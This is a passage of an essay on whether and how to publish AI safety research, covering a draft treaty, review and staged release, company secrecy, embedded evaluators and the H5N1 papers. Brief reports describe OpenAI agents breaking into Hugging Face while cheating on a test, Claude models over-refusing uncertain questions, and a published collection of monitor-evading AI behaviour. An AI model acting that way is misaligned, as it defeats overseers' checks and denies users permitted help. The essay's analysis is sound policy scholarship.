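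The treaty would begin with the United States and China and then expand. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for training runs above 10²². Both limits are far below what the largest models of 2025 needed. An AI chip performs a measurable number of operations per second, so inspectors who know where the chips are can check whether anyone is breaking the limits.

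Limits on computing would not be enough on their own, because research makes training more efficient. The treaty's prohibited limit is 100 times the limit below which training needs no approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after little more than four years, a developer could train a model as capable as one at the prohibited limit without approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group that the treaty would leave unmonitored, could complete the training in about a week. A single discovery could also save years. The transformer, for example, reduced the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

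For this reason, Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It covers:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI across many scattered computers or otherwise evade the limits
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

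Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could do controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent people from doing prohibited work, and from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general ability.

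### What would happen to safety research

The draft's fifteen articles do not expressly exempt alignment research. Article IV allows officials to approve exceptions to the training limits and lists safety evaluations as one example. However, much alignment research involves looking for new ways to build or train systems rather than testing them. Under Article VIII, the effect a result would have on capability is decisive, whatever the researcher intended.

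The treaty would probably still allow some safety research. People could study existing models, which developers could keep running, and train small ones below the lower limit. It is much less clear whether other work would be allowed. RLHF makes general-purpose AI more useful, so officials might have restricted it if the treaty had existed in 2017. MIRI's own secret research might have been illegal too, since the draft would allow restrictions on new approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

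This matters because the treaty is meant to give alignment researchers time. MIRI's *Summary* says the agreement would allow for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once the field had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on which methods work. If the necessity claim is true, the field could never meet those conditions under a ban that also stops work on safe architectures. The draft allows, but doesn't require, officials to avoid this by classifying such work as controlled, so that researchers could do it under supervision but not publish it freely.

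A treaty that works would also weaken the acceleration claim, because a safety result can't much help a reckless developer who can't get the chips or train the system. The case for letting safety research continue is therefore strongest when limits on computing are effective and weakest when secret projects are likely.

### Who decides, and how they check

Borderline cases would go to the Research Controls division of a new international body, and every member state would send a representative to the division. Researchers could ask the division whether their work was allowed, and it could move the boundaries as the technology changed. In an emergency, the head of the international body could change the boundaries immediately for 30 days. A longer change would need the approval of an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto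 it. The procedure for disputes is open only to governments, so a scientist who disagreed with a decision would need a government to take up the case internationally.

Each country would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields, punish violations and receive reports from people who accidentally discover something forbidden. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would have legal protection and could claim asylum abroad. When a company asked to do a medium-sized training run, inspectors would check that it used only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar one would suggest secret research.

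Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because relatively few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical. But about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. A government could keep track of the companies' technical staff fairly easily, but not everyone with basic technical knowledge.

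### Objections to a ban

Research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed. They expect intelligence agencies to find large efforts, and hope the law will deter most scientists, who want respectable jobs. That may slow research greatly, but the people who continue will be those willing to break the law, and they are unlikely to be the most careful.

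The United States and China, the governments at the centre of the treaty, could also obstruct it. Either could block a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because the whole Executive Council would have to agree to the visit. Each would still have its own spies, and the treaty would let other members act against a violator, with military force as a last resort. But it is doubtful that anyone would use force against a nuclear power.

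AI systems that do research create another difficulty. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially by themselves. Since then, Chen, Wen and Kirchner have built automated researchers that invent and test training methods. Inspectors can't learn what such systems are doing by interviewing scientists, so they would have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. The drafters expected this to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

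The objection from free inquiry is that governments would punish people for teaching and publishing ideas. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. Nobody knows whether this "born secret" rule is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide it. AI is also a much broader subject than bomb design. Millions of people study and use methods that might lead to a prohibited result, and they would have to know what is prohibited, even though officials could change the rules overnight.

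Until 1996 the United States treated encryption as a weapon under export law, which held back its development by private companies. People now depend on encryption whenever they bank or shop online. A ban on AI research could prevent similar benefits, and would do so most often when officials were unsure and chose to be careful.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a repressive government could misuse the power to track scientists. They reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, since a handful of people might control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies severe measures. The reply is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is close and likely to be disastrous. It is weaker for people who think superintelligence is decades away, because they would have to accept surveillance now to prevent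 a danger that may look very different by the time it arrives.

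## Publishing openly, after review, or to selected readers

Most safety researchers release their results rather than work in secret or wait for a treaty. They have to decide how soon to release them, how fully and to whom.

### The case for open publication

A safety method protects people only if the builders of advanced AI use it, and its inventors rarely know who those builders will be. Open publication reaches all of them, including companies that would never ask for a private copy. It also lets strangers look for mistakes, as they did with Dewey's value learner.

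The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, universities and advocacy groups, studied how researchers should publish risky work. It argued that openness can be particularly valuable when the stakes are high, because outsiders can study remedies and discuss dangers that the original team overlooked. It thought that the responsible choice in most cases is probably to publish as openly as possible.

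In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* a collection of examples of AI behaviour that evades the monitors meant to catch it. Any developer can use the collection to find weaknesses in its own monitors. People who want to evade those monitors can study it too, but without it, developers would have to find the same weaknesses themselves.

Paul Christiano defended publishing information about what AI systems can do, which looks more dangerous than publishing a safety method. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested language models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. The group had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or details of its agents (programs in which a language model takes one step after another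 towards a goal). Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more, including its test tasks, frank accounts of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company decides how well to guard a model by estimating what a thief could do with it, and governments respond to dangerous abilities they know about. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

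He expected a much smaller effect on the speed of progress. The people pushing hardest for faster AI already work with the models, so they learn little from published tests, while policymakers learn a lot. Extra enthusiasm also achieves less and less when chips and trained staff are scarce. He doubted that many ideas depend on a single publication, since several people had independently got GPT-3 to reason step by step within two months of its release.

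As in his defence of RLHF, Christiano expected faster progress now to mean slower progress later. Suppose that better agents bring AI forward by one day today but give back b days later, and that a day later is worth w times as much as a day now. The net gain, measured in present days, is:

b × w − 1

He guessed that b was 0.5 and that a later day was worth about twice as much for technical safety work (w = 2), which gives a net gain of zero. He expected later days to be worth even more for government policy. If w is 4 and b is still 0.5, the net gain is one day. But he considered any value of b from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, and with b at 0.1 and w at 2, there is a net loss of 0.8 days. His overall "wild guess" was that sharing capability information does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm.

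He did not claim to have made a complete or convincing case. His argument is about measuring existing systems, so it only weakly supports publishing a new training method. He was unsure whether making agents better did good on balance, and he strongly discouraged anyone from making them better as a way to improve safety.

One of his supporting claims, that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, has held up poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. He meant his ratio of 5 to 10 for capability information in general, so it doesn't depend on agents being safe, but it does depend on how badly outsiders would misjudge AI without that information. He expected sharing to matter most in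 the years just after 2023, when he thought most of the risk came from being taken by surprise.

### Review before release

A reviewer who can recognize dangerous results can hold back those few and let the rest through. The simplest review is a checklist that researchers fill in themselves. They know the work best, but the Partnership on AI pointed out that they rarely have training in risk assessment and that publishing helps their careers. It suggested a pool of outside advisers under strict nondisclosure agreements, including security experts, social scientists, representatives of affected communities and science-fiction writers. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, preferred a standing board inside each company, drawn from its safety and security teams. The board would go through a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release.

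The Partnership on AI wanted reviewers to ask who might misuse a result, and how much skill, computing power and time those people have. Publishing a description of the danger gives little help to people who already have the idea and lack only the resources. These are good questions about deliberate misuse, but to test the acceleration claim, reviewers would also have to ask how much sooner publication would let a well-meaning but careless developer build a more capable system.

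Reviewers have more choices than yes or no. Besides choosing between the insight, the code and the trained model, they can choose when to publish. The Partnership on AI distinguished several kinds of timing:

- In a delayed release, the researchers wait until safeguards are ready.
- In a staged release, they publish a weaker version first and watch how people use it.
- In an evented release, they wait for a trigger, such as news that another group is about to publish something similar.
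- In a timed release, they announce the date in advance so that others can prepare.
- In periodic evaluation, they set a date on which to reconsider.

All of these make use of an asymmetry that Wasil and colleagues emphasised, which is that researchers can still publish a result they have withheld but can't undo publication. Suppose a result is equally likely to do 4 units of good or 6 units of harm (the numbers are invented). Publishing it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If the researchers could find out whether it is good or harmful by waiting a year, and the delay reduced the benefit by one unit, they could publish only if it was good. The expected value of waiting is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

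Waiting is useful only if someone looks at the result again. Wasil and colleagues proposed that companies store withheld findings in private, date-stamped archives, so that the companies can release them later and the discoverers can prove they were first. This would remove one personal disincentive to holding back a discovery, since researchers who do so may otherwise lose the credit for it.

The Partnership on AI described several ways review can fail. A company may delay a system to work on safeguards, and a competitor may then launch a similar one without them. Reviewers may misjudge which parts of a paper are safe to publish, and a student may reconstruct what was withheld. Ambitious young researchers may avoid employers that review their papers. A company may also use "responsible publication" as an excuse to protect its intellectual property.

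AI researchers often don't know whom to warn privately before they publish. The Partnership on AI gave the example of a method for making realistic fake video. No company can repair the problem it creates, and the same is true of the imitation voices that Shevlane and Dafoe discussed. A safety result that speeds up AI presents a similar difficulty, because the companies that most need the warning might also use the result carelessly.

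Anthropic's staff described their publication procedure to a reader who worried that alignment papers might also serve as machine learning theory and so help capability research. The company doesn't treat any research area as entirely safe to publish. It compares the expected safety benefit of each release with the risk of acceleration (s and c in the earlier model), which is the right comparison. Difficult cases go through a formal review. But the staff thought it would be irresponsible to explain in detail what they consider safe, so outsiders can't tell how well the company makes this comparison.

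### What companies hold back, and why

A rule designed for safety would restrict results that make AI more capable for as long as they remained dangerous, but would allow the publication of results that embarrass the company. If the rule were designed for profit, the company would restrict results that help competitors until it had used them, and might also suppress the embarrassing ones.

Google DeepMind's reported rules fit the second description better. The Financial Times article *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (April 2025) reported that researchers there needed several approvals to publish and that certain papers faced a six-month embargo. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) shows that the embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI and that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing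 the transformer papers today. A paper that could hasten unsafe AI could still do so after six months, when it has lost much of its commercial value.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the rules reduced scrutiny without any obvious gain in safety. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so the details are less certain than those of a published policy.

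In the same month, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations. Information hazards would be a weak excuse for the omission, because a company can leave sensitive details out of a model card and publish the rest.

These restrictions began before 2025. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports that early in 2023, Google decided to publish AI research only after it had had a chance to use the findings in its products, partly because it feared that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. That spring, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a safety reason for secrecy. He said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful for openness to make sense. But OpenAI was also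 competing fiercely with Google, and secrecy served both safety and competition.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capability research, to avoid speeding up AI, and it still publishes a lot of alignment research. The hardest case for its policy came in November 2026, after METR, an independent nonprofit, had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying that it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI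 developers".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the information was redacted because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

The safety reason is plausible, since an explanation of how a company doubled its pace is the kind of information that the acceleration claim is about. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest offering ever, and a method for faster research is commercially valuable too. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the redactions which reason led to them. A company could make its safety reason more credible by releasing facts that hurt its business and would not help anyone build AI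 faster.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary METR published. METR (2026) disclosed this at the top of the summary. OpenAI has since promised evaluators more independence.

### Open first, closed later

In 2012, Vladimir Nesov proposed that work on Friendly AI start in the open and move to a closed project later. He doubted that a closed project would get started without the open stage. He thought open work would show when researchers understood enough to know what the closed project should do. It would also produce enough theory to persuade brilliant young mathematicians to join.

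The plan follows from Bostrom's later point that early publication does less harm than late publication. Its weakest step is closing the field, because of the research momentum that Wei Dai feared. As an invented example, suppose ten people work on a topic, their number doubles every two years, and the founders could persuade at most 30 people to stop. The founders would then have to close the field within about three years, even if the theory would take ten years to become dangerous.

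Dai's second objection was that Nesov assumed somebody would eventually try to build a Friendly AI directly. If people decided to wait until they had, for example, increased human intelligence, the open stage would have been preparation for a project that never happened, and the published theory would still be available to everybody else.

Google has since gone through a commercial version of open first, closed later. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and by the time the company tightened its publication rules, competitors were already building on that paper. The tighter rules protected new results but couldn't undo the effect of the old one. This supports Dai's point that a late decision can achieve little, but it is weak evidence of how hard safety researchers would try to close in time, because Google was protecting its products rather than the world.

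### Selected readers

Researchers can also get some scrutiny by sharing a result with a few people. The Partnership on AI suggested letting outsiders apply for access, but someone then has to verify applicants' identities, and rejected applicants may complain of gatekeeping.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* describes how the two rivals tested each other's public models in 2025, with some safety filters relaxed, and published their findings at the same time. The tests revealed faults in both companies' models. Several OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions on biological weapons, while two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions they were uncertain about. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated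 to the tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them editorial independence.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about secrecy. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

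Anthropic set out its position ten days later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. The company plans three levels of access, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains:

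| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level |

Six METR employees have the third level of access. They have offices and company computers but can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. If they disagree with a redaction, they can say so in public without revealing what it hides.

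OpenAI's arrangements, which began in November 2026 with four organisations, are narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomed them but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of employee-level access. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the terms would make it easy to hide problems.

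Selected readers can learn things that the public can't. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and concluded that the public one understated how much the company's research was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. This also supports Christiano's view that outsiders still need better information about what AI can do.

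The public has to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. After the redactions, METR said that people must rely on its judgment more than it would like. Evaluators also need the companies to invite them back. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from asking for such help had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already have a joint business group.

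Each new reader also adds a way for the work to leak. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

Embedded evaluation does much less to spread safety methods. An evaluator who finds an excellent safeguard at one company may not be free to describe it to another, and the companies have discussed barring embedded staff from working for two of them at once. Unless the first company publishes the safeguard, its competitors will have to invent their own.

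### The bird flu papers

Governments had already learned how hard selective sharing can be from the case Muehlhauser used as his comparison. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

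In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. *Nature* considered redacting its paper, according to the Partnership on AI. Muehlhauser answered "no" to the question of whether the scientist should publish, which fairly summarized the board's advice at the time.

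American officials tried to design a system that would give the full details to scientists and health authorities who needed them, but they could not settle who would qualify or overcome the legal obstacles quickly enough. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the final answer was yes, about half a year after Muehlhauser had written "no".

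The bird flu case differs from AI safety research in several ways. The board could separate a useful warning, that bird flu might become able to spread between mammals, from the instructions for making it do so, but a theorem about safe self-modification can't be summarized as harmlessly, because stating it reveals most of its content. Health laboratories that track the virus were also an obvious group of readers, and few had any reason to create a pandemic, whereas a safety method has to reach AI developers, some of whom may use it to build an unsafe system.

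The board could also describe the harm it feared, and both governments had some power over the researchers through funding and export rules. By contrast, nobody in 2011 could say how a better theory of logical uncertainty might be misused, and no official body reviewed such work. The order of events does carry over to AI. The board could reverse its advice within months only because the journals had waited. If they had published in December, a later decision to withhold the details would have been useless.

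### Comparing the options

The table includes full secrecy, the rule that MIRI adopted, for comparison:

| Option | Speed of adoption | Scrutiny | Leakage | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Fastest | Anyone can check | Everyone has it | None |
| Review, then publication | Slower by the length of the review | Reviewers first, then anyone | Low until release | Full until release |
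| Selected readers | Fast only if the readers build AI | Expert but narrow | Rises with each reader | Good until someone leaks |
| Secrecy | Only inside the organisation | Colleagues only | Lowest | Full until someone leaks |

Researchers can publish a restricted result later, but they can't undo publication. A team with a new safeguard can test it privately, show it to engineers at several AI companies, and publish it after looking for ways it might speed up unsafe work. This sequence delays adoption by some months. The delay isn't worthwhile for a routine result that others would publish soon anyway, but it makes much more sense for a method that could, like RLHF, turn an awkward research system into a popular product.
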